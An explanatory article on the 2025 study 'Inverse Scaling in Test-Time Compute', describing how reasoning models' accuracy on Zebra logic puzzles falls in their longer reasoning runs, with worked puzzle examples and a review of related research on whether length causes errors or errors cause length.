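# Declining accuracy on Zebra logic puzzles as reasoning length grows

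## Zebra puzzles and how the study varied reasoning length

In 2025, researchers tested nine AI models on Zebra logic puzzles and found that each was less accurate in its longer attempts than in its shorter ones. When the researchers instead told the models to think longer, accuracy mostly rose or fluctuated with no clear trend.

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) reported both results in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*. They did the work in the Anthropic Fellows Program, a research program run by the company that makes the Claude models, with co-authors from the University of Edinburgh and several other institutions. The paper appeared as a preprint in July 2025 and in the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* that December. Besides solving Zebra puzzles, models had to count two objects in a text full of irrelevant numbers or computer code, or predict students' grades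 from their habits.

### The puzzles

A Zebra puzzle describes a row of people and several categories of things, such as pets, drinks and sports. Each person has a different item from each category. Clues link the items to positions or to one another, and only one arrangement satisfies every clue. The name comes from a well-known older puzzle that asks who owns the zebra.

A very small one shows how the solving goes. Three people stand in a row in positions 1, 2 and 3. One owns a cat, one a dog and one a zebra, and one of the three drinks tea. There are three clues:

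- The tea drinker is at position 2.
- The cat owner is immediately to the left of the tea drinker.
- The zebra owner is not at position 2.

The task is to find the zebra owner's position. The tea drinker is at position 2, so the cat owner must be at 1. That leaves 2 and 3 for the dog and the zebra. The last clue rules out 2 for the zebra, so the zebra is at 3 and the dog is at 2.

No clue gives the zebra's position directly, so the solver has to combine clues, and each step depends on the ones before it. If someone misreads the second clue and puts the cat to the right of the tea drinker, at position 3, the zebra has to go in position 1, and nothing in this small puzzle contradicts that. In a bigger puzzle, another clue would probably conflict with the cat's position, perhaps many steps later, and the solver would have to go back and look for the error.

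Larger puzzles use more kinds of clue. *ZebraLogic* (Lin et al., 2025) uses a typical set: an item is or is not at a given position, two items belong to the same person, two people stand side by side, one stands somewhere to the left of another, or one or two people stand between them. Each clue translates into a formal constraint, as *Rewarding Novel Deductions* (2026) points out, and the solution is the only assignment that meets all the constraints. The puzzles are attractive for testing because their right answers are indisputable.

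Gema and colleagues took 200 Zebra puzzles from BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a benchmark that Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues introduced in *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025) because the best models had come close to perfect scores on many tasks in its predecessor. The puzzles follow the approach of *Causal Language Modeling Can Elicit Search and Reasoning Capabilities on Logic Puzzles* (Shah, Dikkala and colleagues, 2024), which used Zebra puzzles and Sudoku to study how far a model can learn to reason from next-word prediction.

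The grids range from 5×5 to 8×8. An 8×8 puzzle has eight people and eight categories, which makes 64 cells to fill. Gema and colleagues print one that covers hobbies, flowers, sports, book genres, American football teams, motorbikes, gemstones and soft drinks. The model only has to give one position, such as that of the person who supports the Tennessee Titans. With n people in the row, a blind guess is therefore right one time in n, which is 20% of the time on a 5×5 puzzle and 12.5% on an 8×8. A model can also answer correctly with part of the grid empty or wrong.

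The puzzles of the three smaller sizes also contain distracting clues, which make a puzzle harder but aren't needed to solve it. In the three-person puzzle above, "the dog owner is not at position 1" would be a distracting clue, since it is true but the other clues already determine the solution. The 8×8 puzzles have no distracting clues, because adding them would have made the text too long. A sample five-person puzzle in Gema and colleagues has clues numbered up to 119, while the clues in the printed eight-person puzzle go up to 51. Grid size is therefore a poor guide to how much a model has to read, and the 8×8 puzzles differ from the rest both in grid size and in having no distracting clues.

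Some Zebra benchmarks have no spare clues. The program that generates *ZebraLogic* puzzles deletes clues until removing any other would allow a second solution. *MultiZebraLogic* (2025) provides some direct evidence that spare clues matter. In its experiment, five "red herring" clues lowered the accuracy of o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, by about 3 percentage points on average. The drop was about 15 ± 7 points on the larger 4×5 puzzles, while small puzzles stayed easy for the model with or without the extra clues.

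### Reasoning models and test-time compute

A language model produces text in tokens, pieces of about three quarters of a word. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out its reasoning before it answers. This written reasoning is called the reasoning trace, and the Zebra result concerns its length in tokens. A run is one attempt by one model at one puzzle.

Each extra token a model generates adds to its test-time compute, which is the computation used to answer a question rather than to train the model. The two main ways to increase test-time compute are sequential scaling, which lengthens a single reasoning trace, and parallel scaling, which runs the model several times and combines the answers, for instance by majority vote. Gema and colleagues studied sequential scaling. They ran models several times on the same puzzle, but scored each run separately instead of combining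 the answers.

It was reasonable to expect longer traces to help, because a model can reread and build on its earlier deductions, and a Zebra puzzle requires many of them. Gema and colleagues estimate about 100 tokens per cell, so an error-free solver would need about 2,500 tokens to complete a 5×5 grid and 6,400 for an 8×8. A shorter trace may still reach the answer, since the question concerns only one position, but a very short one leaves little room for the necessary deductions.

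Test scores also favored reasoning models. Across all of BIG-Bench Extra Hard, Kazemi and colleagues measured 54.2% accuracy for the best reasoning model and 23.9% for the best general-purpose one. The gap is large, but the models also differ in training, so it doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. Longer reasoning had become one of the main ways to improve language models, and according to Zhou, Ling and colleagues in *When More Thinking Hurts*, researchers had implicitly assumed that more thinking always gives better results. Researchers already complained that models "overthink", but mostly because the extra tokens added expense and delay for little gain.

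In inverse scaling, accuracy falls as some resource grows, instead of rising as expected. The term first described tasks on which larger models do worse than smaller ones, for example by being more confident in popular falsehoods. Gema and colleagues asked whether accuracy can also fall as reasoning gets longer.

### Three ways of varying the length

To find out, they needed long and short reasoning traces on the same puzzles. They got them in three ways.

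In the controlled set-up, the researchers tried to set the length of the model's reasoning. The prompt gives the model an approximate budget of thinking tokens and adds, in capitals, "YOU MUST USE ALL OF YOUR THINKING TOKENS". It also includes a keyword that changes as the budget rises, from "think" through "think harder" to "ultrathink", an idea taken from the documentation of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. For most models, the budget is a number such as 1,024, 2,048 or 4,096, up to a maximum of 16,384. OpenAI's models instead have a built-in setting with low, medium and high levels. In a further condition, the researchers turned reasoning off and instructed the model to answer directly. OpenAI's models don't have this option, so their results begin at "low".

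Each model tried each puzzle three times at every budget. Each point on the resulting graph shows average accuracy against the average number of tokens the model wrote, for all puzzles of one grid size at one budget. The number of tokens written differs from the number requested because the models follow the instruction only loosely. All of them write more when the budget is higher, but not in proportion, and DeepSeek R1 writes far more than the Claude or OpenAI models do for the same prompt.

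In the natural set-up, the prompt asks the model to reason step by step and then answer. It doesn't mention a budget, so the length depends on how the model's reasoning unfolds. Each model tried each puzzle five times. The runs can differ a lot because a language model picks its tokens partly at random. For the eight-person puzzle mentioned above, the shortest trace that Gema and colleagues print has 6,205 tokens and the longest has 21,774.

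Pooling runs from different puzzles can make longer reasoning look less accurate even when length has no effect, because hard puzzles take longer and also produce more errors. In an invented example, a model makes five runs at a hard puzzle, of 7,000, 9,000, 12,000, 15,000 and 20,000 tokens, and gets two of them right, with no connection between length and success. On an easier puzzle of the same size, it makes five runs of between 3,000 and 6,000 tokens and gets them all right. Sorting the ten runs by length gives 100% accuracy for the five shortest and 40% for the five longest, but only because the five longest all come from the hard puzzle.

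Gema and colleagues avoided this by ranking the runs within each puzzle by length. The hard puzzle's shortest run, at 7,000 tokens, has rank 1, and its longest, at 20,000 tokens, has rank 5. The easier puzzle's runs also get ranks 1 to 5. Each point on the graph averages the runs of one rank across all puzzles of one grid size, so it includes one run from the hard puzzle and one from the easy puzzle. With many pairs of puzzles like these, accuracy would be about 70% at every rank, and the graph would correctly be flat. A fall in accuracy from rank 1 to rank 5 therefore cannot come from the mix of puzzles.

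Rank measures a run's length only relative to other runs on the same puzzle. The longest run on an easy puzzle may well be shorter than the shortest run on a hard one, so a point at rank 5 represents runs that were long for their puzzle, but not necessarily long in tokens. Ranking also holds only the puzzle constant, not how well a particular attempt happened to go.

In the cautioned set-up, as in the controlled one, the prompt gives the model a token budget, but it also states that the model need not use all of it before answering. This set-up uses five budgets between 1,024 and 16,384 tokens. As before, each model made three attempts at every budget, and each point on the graph represents one budget. Gema and colleagues report results in this condition for the Claude and OpenAI models.

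All the graphs have error bars. Gema and colleagues justify their way of calculating them by noting that a point is typically based on thousands of questions, but there are only 200 Zebra puzzles. If the puzzles divide evenly among the four grid sizes, a point in the natural set-up is based on 50 runs, and at an accuracy near 50% the 95% confidence interval is about 14 percentage points either way. Pooling all four sizes reduces that to about 7, so a difference of a few points along one of these curves means very little.

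### The models and their token counts

The nine models came from four developers:

| Developer | Models |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4 |
| OpenAI | o3-mini, o4-mini, o3 |
| Alibaba (Qwen team) | Qwen3-32B, QwQ-32B |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek R1 |

The Qwen and DeepSeek models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download them, and the researchers ran them on their own hardware. They used a compressed copy of DeepSeek R1 that stores its parameters at lower precision. All nine models date from the first half of 2025, and stronger ones have since replaced them.

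The reasoning lengths are less reliable for the Claude models than for the rest of the nine. OpenAI reports how many reasoning tokens each response used, and the researchers could count the tokens themselves for the open-weight models. Anthropic does not supply a count, so Gema and colleagues estimated Claude's lengths by running the text of its reasoning through the tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) of OpenAI's o1. This should have little effect on the ranking of a Claude model's five runs at a puzzle, since they counted all five with the same tokenizer and a longer text will nearly always have more tokens. But it is unwise to read much into a comparison between, say, 8,000 tokens from Claude and 8,000 from o3.

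## What the study found, and the explanation from loss of focus

In the natural set-up, where the models chose how long to reason, all nine were less accurate in their longer runs than in their shorter ones. In the controlled set-up, where the models were instructed to use all of a set reasoning budget, four became more accurate as the budget grew and the other five showed no clear trend. In the cautioned set-up, where the models were free to stop early, the results were mixed.

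The table shows how accuracy changed as reasoning got longer. The first two results columns follow the summary table where Gema and colleagues classify each trend, and the last follows the descriptions in their appendix.

| Model | Natural | Controlled | Cautioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | falls | rises | rises |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | falls | rises | rises, falls, recovers |
| Claude Opus 4 | falls | rises | rises, falls, recovers |
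| o3-mini | falls | rises | falls |
| o4-mini | falls | no clear trend | falls |
| o3 | falls | no clear trend | stable |
| Qwen3-32B | falls | no clear trend | not reported |
| QwQ-32B | falls | no clear trend | not reported |
| DeepSeek R1 | falls | no clear trend | not reported |

### How large a change counts as a trend

Gema and colleagues call a trend rising or falling only if accuracy changes by more than 2 percentage points and the 95% confidence intervals don't overlap. A change of less than 2 points is "flat", and a larger change with overlapping intervals is "noisy".

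The requirement that the intervals not overlap is much harder to meet than the 2-point minimum. Even with all the grid sizes pooled, two ranks in the natural set-up have to differ by about 14 points near 50% accuracy, or about 11 points near 20% or 80%, before their intervals separate. If Gema and colleagues calculated the intervals in the usual way, all nine models must have lost roughly that much or more.

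The agreement between models is also hard to explain by chance. If length were unrelated to accuracy, each model would be as likely to do better in its longest runs as in its shortest, and all nine would do worse in their longest runs only about one time in 500.

The same strictness makes a "noisy" result weak evidence against a trend. In the controlled set-up, each budget has 600 runs, and the interval is still about 4 points either way if the runs are treated as independent. A real rise or fall of 5 points could therefore be classed as noisy, and the five models without a clear trend may have improved or declined somewhat.

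In an earlier test of the Zebra puzzles, Kazemi and colleagues, who created the benchmark, measured 67.5% accuracy for o3-mini at its high setting and 8% for DeepSeek R1, which is below the 15.4% they give for random guessing. They explain that most scores below chance came from models that couldn't finish within their usable output length and degenerated, so no answer could be extracted.

This matters for the natural set-up because R1's accuracy fell most steeply there among the three models that Gema and colleagues discuss in detail. If some of R1's longest runs broke down in the same way, part of its decline would come from missing answers rather than faulty deductions.

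### The shape of the controlled and cautioned results

"Rises" is a simplification for some of the Claude models. In the controlled set-up, Claude Opus 4's accuracy rose with a moderate amount of reasoning, then fell, then rose again at the longest lengths. Gema and colleagues suggest that the model may have several competing strategies. The Claude results also start with reasoning turned off, so some of the improvement may come from going from no reasoning to a little. That can't explain the rise for o3-mini, because its results start at its low reasoning setting.

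The two set-ups also cover different lengths. Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 wrote longer traces when they chose the length themselves than when the prompt gave them a budget. If accuracy starts to fall only in very long traces, the decline could appear in the natural set-up but be mostly absent from the controlled one.

The most puzzling results are o3-mini's. Its accuracy rose with the reasoning budget when the prompt required it to use every token, but fell in the cautioned set-up, where the prompt allowed it to stop early. This drop is one of the few signs in the study that a larger budget can hurt accuracy on Zebra puzzles. The evidence is weak, though, because the summary table leaves out the cautioned set-up and the appendix describes the curves without applying the rule for trends.

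### Where the paper disagrees with itself

The paper gives conflicting accounts of three models in the controlled set-up:

- **DeepSeek R1.** The main text reports "pronounced inverse scaling across all configurations". The summary table marks the trend as noisy, and the appendix on the nine models calls it flat to noisy.
- **o3.** The summary table marks it as noisy, and the main text agrees, adding that the drops stay within the confidence intervals. A caption and a later appendix describe the same results as inverse scaling.
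- **o4-mini.** The summary table and the appendix on the nine models call it noisy, while the later appendix reports that accuracy rises.

The summary table is the best guide because it applies a stated rule and the appendix on the nine models is consistent with it. The disagreement over o3 is mostly about wording, since its accuracy dropped, but not by enough to count. The disagreement over R1 is more important because, if R1 did get much worse as its budget grew, it would be the clearest case of a model harmed by an instruction to reason longer. Gema and colleagues kept the sentence about R1 in the journal version.

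The July preprint also mistakenly repeats the caption for the controlled set-up under the graphs of all nine models in the natural set-up. The repeated caption includes the statement that Claude Sonnet 3.7 improves with length, but the summary table and the appendix text both report that it declines. Both captions also give the smallest grid as 4×4, although the puzzles start at 5×5.

The paper's headline claim, that all models get worse with extended reasoning on complex deductive tasks, holds for Zebra puzzles only in the natural set-up. Gema and colleagues make this claim on their project page. According to the abstract, "all models" have difficulty maintaining focus on such tasks.

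### The explanation from loss of focus

To find out why the longer runs did worse, Gema and colleagues read the shortest and longest traces from the natural set-up. In the shortest, the model worked through the clues systematically and moved directly from one deduction to the next. In the longest, it often tried one hypothesis after another, especially when trying to resolve a contradiction. It tended to explore every possible arrangement and second-guess its earlier deductions. The researchers conclude that too much self-doubt distracts the model from solving the puzzle.

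Zebra puzzles give this kind of wandering many chances to cause errors. Each time a model tries an arrangement, it adds placements to the trace that may be false, and it generates the rest of its reasoning from text that mixes them with true ones. After many attempts, it has to keep track of which placements the clues require and which it only supposed. Doubting a correct deduction can be worse, because every later step that relied on it loses its support.

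A model that reasons quite well at each step could still become less reliable over a long trace, because small risks of error add up. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model has a 2% chance of throwing out a correct deduction each time it rechecks one. The chance that it has thrown out at least one is 18% after 10 rechecks and 55% after 40.

Rechecking also catches real mistakes, and Gema and colleagues acknowledge that thorough error checking is valuable. Longer reasoning lowers accuracy in this way only if rechecking introduces more wrong answers than it corrects. That depends on how well the model can tell a sound deduction from an unsound one.

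This explanation can account for differences between runs on the same puzzle, since the model may happen to start systematically in one run and without focus in another.

The explanation from loss of focus fits the controlled set-up less well. Gema and colleagues suggest that a stated budget may make a model more cautious about undirected exploration, which would explain why the decline is weaker there. But the prompt in that set-up included an instruction to use all the tokens, which one would expect to encourage extra exploration, if it had any effect.

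### The Tennessee Titans puzzle

Gema and colleagues illustrate the difference with two attempts at the eight-person puzzle about the Tennessee Titans supporter. According to two clues, the squash player is immediately to the left of the person who likes fishing, who is immediately to the left of the Titans supporter. This block of three could go in six places in the row of eight.

The clues put dancing, which is a hobby, at position 6. They put tennis and the Baltimore Ravens at position 7. In its correct run, the model also worked out that the person at position 3 plays ice hockey, has welding as a hobby and supports the Philadelphia Eagles, and that the person at position 4 plays soccer. That is enough to rule out all but one of the six placements:

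| Positions of squash, fishing and the Titans | Conflict |
|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | Position 3 supports the Eagles |
| 2, 3, 4 | Position 3 has welding as a hobby |
| 3, 4, 5 | Position 3 plays ice hockey |
| 4, 5, 6 | Position 4 plays soccer |
| 5, 6, 7 | Position 6 has dancing as a hobby, and position 7 supports the Ravens |
| 6, 7, 8 | None |

The last placement works because position 6 has a hobby but no sport yet, and position 7 has a sport but no hobby yet. The Titans supporter is at position 8.

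The model's shortest run reached this answer in 6,205 tokens, close to the 6,400 that Gema and colleagues estimate for filling in a whole 8×8 grid. The model first tried 4-5-6 and 5-6-7, but neither worked. It then identified dancing as a hobby, not a sport, which left position 6 free for the squash player.

The longest run took 21,774 tokens, about three and a half times as many. The model kept running into conflicts and began to doubt that the ice hockey player supported the Eagles. That deduction was sound, because one clue links ice hockey to welding and another links welding to the Eagles. Later, the model considered the right placement, noting that squash could go at position 6, fishing at 7 and the Titans at 8, where the sport, hobby and team were still open.

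The model dropped this in the written answer that follows the trace. There it proposed 6-7-8 again, but rejected it because position 6 already had dancing and position 7 already had tennis. This confuses hobbies with sports, since a person can like dancing and play squash, or play tennis and like fishing. The model then correctly wrote that position 6 still had no sport and position 7 still had no hobby, which is why 6-7-8 works. But it went on to try 5-6-7, found that fishing clashed with dancing, settled on 3-4-5 and answered 5.

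This fits the loss-of-focus explanation well, though not perfectly. The model had found the right placement and the reasons for it, but failed to hold on to them. However, the decisive mistake came after the long trace had ended, and the model could have mixed up two categories in a short run too. The shorter run also included failed hypotheses and a change of direction, so the two runs differ mainly in how much the model wandered.

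### The role of distracting clues

Distracting clues can't have caused the failure on the Titans puzzle, because the 8×8 puzzles don't have any. Such clues may still contribute to the decline on the smaller grids. Kazemi and colleagues added them to raise the difficulty, and kept revising the benchmark's tasks until two reference models, one of them a reasoning model, both scored below 70%.

A distracting clue in a Zebra puzzle is true, so a model that reads it correctly can't derive a false placement from it. The clue can still do harm by using up tokens, or by giving the model one more thing to misread or to check a doubtful arrangement against. A model that rereads the clues many times also rereads the distracting ones, so they could plausibly make a loss of focus worse.

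In the controlled results, o3 became more accurate on the 8×8 puzzles as its reasoning budget grew, while its accuracy on most of the smaller grids fluctuated. According to a caption in the preprint, the other OpenAI models and the open-weight models also often improved on 8×8 grids, even where they got worse on smaller ones. These results may mean that longer reasoning helps if a puzzle has no distracting clues.

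Grid size could produce the same pattern without distracting clues. An 8×8 grid takes far more tokens to complete than a 5×5, so a model with a small token budget is more likely to run out on the larger puzzle, and a bigger budget would help more there. Separating the two causes would require testing puzzles of the same size, with and without distracting clues, at several budgets.

In the natural set-up, the decline appears across the grid sizes. Distracting clues may add to it, but it doesn't depend on them.

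### How common the pattern is

The natural set-up produced 9,000 Zebra runs, and the Titans example describes two of them. Gema and colleagues write that the longest answers "often" show excessive hypothesis testing, but they don't give a count, so it is unclear whether this happened in most of the long runs or only in a minority.

Comparing the extremes also leaves out the middle three of the five runs. If loss of focus causes the decline, runs of medium length should show an intermediate amount of lost focus. In the printed example, the short run is correct and the long run is wrong, so any feature associated with wrong answers will look like a feature of long runs, even if it is just as common in short runs that fail.

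A better test would have someone read a random sample of runs, without knowing whether the final answers were right, and record how often the model abandoned a sound deduction. This would be possible for the open-weight models, whose full traces are available. It would be harder for OpenAI's o3-mini and o3, because Gema and colleagues say they could not analyze those models' reasoning traces. The accuracy of both models fell in the natural set-up, but that they lost focus is inferred from other models' traces.

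## Does length cause the errors, or do errors cause the length?

Longer runs may do worse because the model loses focus, or an early mistake may cause both the length and the wrong answer. A model that misreads a clue early on will meet contradictions later, and may write thousands of tokens trying to resolve them. The misreading also makes it less likely to find the right answer.

This fits the wandering that Gema and colleagues saw when models tried to resolve contradictions. Every puzzle has a solution, so a contradiction means the model has already made a mistake, unless it is deliberately trying out an arrangement. The wandering could therefore result from an earlier error.

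The objection applies to the natural set-up, because ranking runs on the same puzzle doesn't remove the difference between a lucky and an unlucky attempt, but it doesn't apply to the averages in the controlled set-up. A confused run may still be longer than other runs with the same budget, but the researchers chose the budget before the run began, so confusion couldn't affect which average the run counted toward.

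### An example in which length does no harm

An invented example shows how large a decline this can produce. Suppose each run at a puzzle has a 60% chance of starting well. Runs that start well are short and are right 90% of the time, while runs that start badly are long and are right 30% of the time. Among runs with the same kind of start, length makes no difference to accuracy.

The model makes five runs, ranked from shortest to longest. The shortest run starts well unless all five start badly, which happens about 1% of the time (0.4⁵). The longest starts well only if all five do, which happens about 8% of the time (0.6⁵). The last column of the table shows the results if a larger budget raises the accuracy of the bad runs from 30% to 45%.

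| Rank by length | Chance that the run started well | Accuracy | Accuracy with a larger budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (shortest) | 99% | 89% | 90% |
| 2 | 91% | 85% | 86% |
| 3 | 68% | 71% | 76% |
| 4 | 34% | 50% | 60% |
| 5 (longest) | 8% | 35% | 48% |
| All runs | 60% | 66% | 72% |

Accuracy falls by more than 50 points from the shortest run to the longest, although length does not cause the drop. The larger budget raises overall accuracy from 66% to 72%, but accuracy still falls steeply when runs are ranked by length. The Claude models and o3-mini showed a similar pattern on Zebra puzzles. Their accuracy rose with a larger budget in the controlled set-up and fell as reasoning grew longer in the natural one.

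Ranking alone therefore can't separate the two explanations. A better test is to intervene in the reasoning, for instance by cutting a run short, editing it or assigning its length. Several groups have done this, but on mathematics, science and image understanding questions instead of Zebra puzzles.

### How early the damage happens

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Re2*, collected 128 runs per problem from two small models. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct attempted AMC 2023, an American school mathematics contest. DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, a reasoning model, attempted AIME 2025, a harder contest. Longer runs were less accurate even on the same problem, so the pattern in the natural set-up isn't limited to Zebra puzzles.

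The researchers then took runs that ended in a wrong answer, cut them off after 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of their text, and had the model continue from there. They compared the accuracy of these continuations with the model's accuracy from scratch. If a model solves a problem 40% of the time from scratch but only 10% of the time from a given cut, the relative drop is 75%. Most of the wrong runs already showed a significant drop at the 20% cut.

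This is good evidence that much of the damage happens before a run has become long. If the first fifth of a wrong run were no worse than usual, the model should have done about as well continuing from there as starting from scratch. The drops grew at later cuts, but that is harder to interpret because a later cut leaves more of the model's mistakes in place, whether or not length itself does any harm.

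Wang and colleagues also read some of the runs and concluded that the long ones typically result from critical mistakes early on. The examples they print are more ambiguous. In one problem, the task is to count the positive perfect squares below 2023 that are divisible by 5. In the longer run, the model correctly found eight, the squares 25n² for n from 1 to 8. It then listed squares to check this result, but dropped the requirement that they be divisible by 5 and answered 44.

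In the AIME example, the model's longer run included the correct equation of a line, which the short run had used to get the right answer. The model then derived the equation again from misread coordinates and used the wrong version. In both examples, it had a correct result and lost it while rechecking, which is closer to loss of focus than to a bad start.

The researchers' training results better fit the explanation that errors cause the length. With a standard training method, wrong runs were noticeably longer than right ones, and the researchers observed that in many failed runs the model was trying to extend or patch a flawed beginning. After they trained a model to start again when it was stuck, right and wrong runs had similar lengths.

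### What failed attempts do to the rest of a run

In *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025) ran ten reasoning models 16 times on each question. The questions were 300 American contest mathematics problems from HARP and the 198 graduate-level science questions in GPQA Diamond. For most of the models, shorter runs were more accurate than longer runs on the same question.

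Claude 3.7 Sonnet then turned each trace into a diagram of its steps and marked those that belonged to abandoned attempts. The failed share is the percentage of steps marked this way, so a trace with 10 marked steps out of 40 has a failed share of 25%. A lower failed share went with higher accuracy for all ten models on both sets of questions, and the failed share predicted correctness more consistently than length did. Length may therefore matter mostly as a rough sign of how much of the trace went into failed attempts.

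The timing of the first failed step made little or no difference to the outcome. This counts against the simplest version of the rival explanation, in which a bad start determines the result. The evidence isn't decisive, because failed steps don't include mistakes the model didn't detect.

Feng and colleagues tested cause and effect in two ways. First, they generated 64 runs for each AIME 2025 problem and picked the run with the lowest failed share, which raised accuracy by roughly 5 to 13 points over a random pick. They treat the gain as causal evidence, but choosing among finished runs doesn't change any of them, so the failed share would work just as well for picking good runs if it were only a symptom of error.

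The second test did change the runs. The researchers took 80 wrong HARP traces from DeepSeek R1 and 160 from GPT-oss-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, and found the first and last failed attempts in each. They had the model continue from each of those points with the failed attempt left in, replaced by a short summary, or removed.

| Model and failed attempt | Left in | Summarized | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
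| DeepSeek R1, first | 20.9% | 28.1% | 29.4% |
| DeepSeek R1, last | 9.7% | 22.6% | 23.8% |
| GPT-oss-120B, first | 28.1% | 29.5% | 36.4% |
| GPT-oss-120B, last | 16.5% | 25.2% | 27.3% |

The text before the failed attempt was the same in all three conditions, so the attempt itself must have lowered the chance of success, even though the model had already abandoned it. This result is the best evidence for the mechanism behind loss of focus.

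The content of a failed attempt seems to lower accuracy too, not just its length. For GPT-oss-120B, removing the first failed attempt recovered 8.4 points of accuracy, while replacing it with a short summary recovered only about 1.5, so the summary was nearly as harmful as the full attempt.

The failed attempts in this test may also be worse than usual, since they all come from runs that ended in wrong answers. A failed attempt at a Zebra puzzle can help by ruling out an arrangement, and the short, correct run on the Titans puzzle included two failed attempts.

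These results suggest that both explanations can be true of the same run. An early error leads to failed attempts, which lengthen the run and make further errors more likely.

### Right answers that models lose

If continued reasoning causes errors, a model should sometimes reach the right answer and then lose it. Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, looked for such cases by interrupting each trace after every line and making the model answer immediately. They call it "harmful overthinking" when the model answers correctly at some interruption but ends with a wrong answer.

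Most of their tests involve questions about images, but they also ran two models on text alone. Qwen3 reached a right answer but finished with a wrong one on 33.3% of AIME 2025 problems and 22.1% of GPQA questions. InternS1 did so on 33.3% and 20.3%. If Qwen3 had always stopped at its first right answer, its AIME accuracy would have been 91.7% instead of 58.3%.

That overstates the harm, because stopping at the first right answer requires knowing the answer, and a trace with hundreds of lines gives the model hundreds of chances to guess it. On a multiple-choice question with four options, five independent guesses include the right one 76% of the time. Guessing explains less on AIME, where the answer can be any whole number from 0 to 999. Caldarella and colleagues also found more harmful overthinking on free-form questions than on multiple-choice ones, the opposite of what guessing would produce.

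They report that after a model's first right answer, its chance of still being right fell to about 20% over the next 100 or so lines. But only runs that continue that long count toward the figure, and in those runs the model may have been confused from the start. The ranked Zebra results have the same problem.

Their test of early stopping is more informative, because the stopping rule doesn't depend on knowing the correct answer. They ended a run once the model had given the same answer at several interruptions in a row. When the rule required five matching answers, average accuracy on the image benchmarks fell from 66.5% to 64.3%, and when it required two, accuracy fell to 63.2%. In the full runs, then, the reasoning after the stopping point corrected more answers than it spoiled.

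Zhou and colleagues set the reasoning length directly. They tested two open-weight models with 32 billion parameters on 60 AIME problems from 2024 and 2025, with budgets from 500 to 16,000 tokens. If a model tried to finish early, they added the word "Wait" to make it continue, and they cut it off when it reached the budget. The accuracy of the stronger model, DeepSeek-R1-32B, rose from 28.2% at 500 tokens to 55.8% at 12,000, then fell to 54.9% at 16,000. On GPQA Diamond, its accuracy peaked at 55.6% at 10,000 tokens, then fell to 53.1%.

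Confused models reasoning for longer can't explain these declines, because the researchers set the token budgets. But the AIME decline is smaller than one problem out of 60, and the word "Wait" may itself encourage a model to doubt a sound answer. The improvement up to 12,000 tokens is by far the larger effect.

They also counted how often an answer changed as the budget grew. Past about 7,000 tokens, they report more changes from right to wrong than from wrong to right. This conflicts with their accuracy figures, since DeepSeek-R1-32B was more accurate at 16,000 tokens than at 8,000. The right-to-wrong count also grows from 31 to 83 as the starting budget rises, when it should shrink, because each count is supposed to include every change from that budget up to 16,000 tokens.

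The paper's reading of individual cases is more useful. In 54 of 80 cases where the model changed a right answer to a wrong one, it explicitly reconsidered the correct answer and rejected it. Models do therefore reason their way from right answers to wrong ones, but this doesn't show whether they do so more often than they correct wrong answers.

Training is another way to change length. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not to Think*, rewarded Qwen3-1.7B for answers that were right and short. The model's reasoning became shorter, and its accuracy rose on a notable fraction of the mathematics questions it had previously solved between a quarter and half of the time. The shorter reasoning may not have caused the improvement, because the training also rewarded right answers. Scores on questions selected for low scores also tend to rise on a second measurement.

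In the same experiments, the larger Qwen3-4B at first wrote less under this reward but later wrote more, despite the length penalty. The increase came mainly from its wrong answers. He and colleagues suspect that the pressure to be brief had damaged the model's ability to complete a solution, which would mean that failure was making the runs longer.

### Stronger evidence from a counting task

The clearest evidence that longer reasoning can cause errors comes from Misleading Math, another task in the original study. One question states that you have a board game and a video game, adds several irrelevant percentages, and asks how many games you have. Each of the task's 2,500 questions contains one to five distracting statements, and the answer is always 2.

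In the controlled set-up, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100% with little or no reasoning to about 85–90% with extended reasoning. Accuracy also fell for the other two Claude models. Gema and colleagues tested every question at every reasoning budget, so neither harder questions nor confused runs can explain the fall. This result is therefore stronger causal evidence than the ranked Zebra result.

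The prompt might have caused some of the decline, because telling a model to use thousands of tokens on a trivial question suggests that the question is harder than it looks. However, the Claude models' accuracy also fell in the cautioned set-up, where they were told that they didn't need to use the whole budget.

The board game question shows how the error can happen. Claude Opus 4 answered 2 with reasoning turned off. With a budget of 16,384 tokens, it concluded more than once that there were two games, but kept returning to the percentages. It eventually multiplied 13 (from "13% probability") by 2 and answered 26.

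Among the other models, o3 and o3-mini stayed close to perfect at every budget, while Qwen3-32B and QwQ-32B were more accurate with some reasoning than with none. DeepSeek R1 showed no clear decline in the controlled set-up, but in the natural set-up its accuracy on questions with five distracting statements fell from 70% to 30%. The Zebra results show the same difference between set-ups. At least for R1, much of the decline in the natural set-up may come from runs in which the reasoning was already confused.

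The counting task also left much less room for improvement than Zebra puzzles do. Claude Opus 4 could answer nearly every counting question without reasoning, so extra tokens could barely raise its accuracy but could lower it a lot. On Zebra puzzles, the model's accuracy rose with its reasoning budget. Longer reasoning may do some harm there too, but over the budgets in the study, its benefits were larger for this model.

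### Runs that may not have finished

Token limits could also produce a decline in the natural set-up without any loss of focus. Gema and colleagues argue that the limits of 16,000 tokens for reasoning and 10,000 for output left the models enough room for even an 8×8 grid. But they estimated 6,400 tokens for such a grid by assuming no backtracking, and the long trace for the Titans puzzle ran to 21,774 tokens, well over the stated reasoning limit.

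The researchers don't explain the discrepancy. The two limits may have worked as a single allowance of about 26,000 tokens, or the natural set-up may have had a different limit. If the trace came from a Claude model, its length is only an estimate, but the estimate would have to be about a third too high to explain the discrepancy.

The study also doesn't report how runs were scored if they reached a limit before giving an answer. Counting them as wrong would lower accuracy mainly at the highest ranks, because a run that hits the limit is almost always among the longest for its puzzle. Suppose accuracy would otherwise be 60% at every rank, but on one puzzle in five the longest run (rank 5) hits the limit and gives no answer. Accuracy at rank 5 then falls to 48%. This 12-point drop is close to what the study's rule requires for a declining trend.

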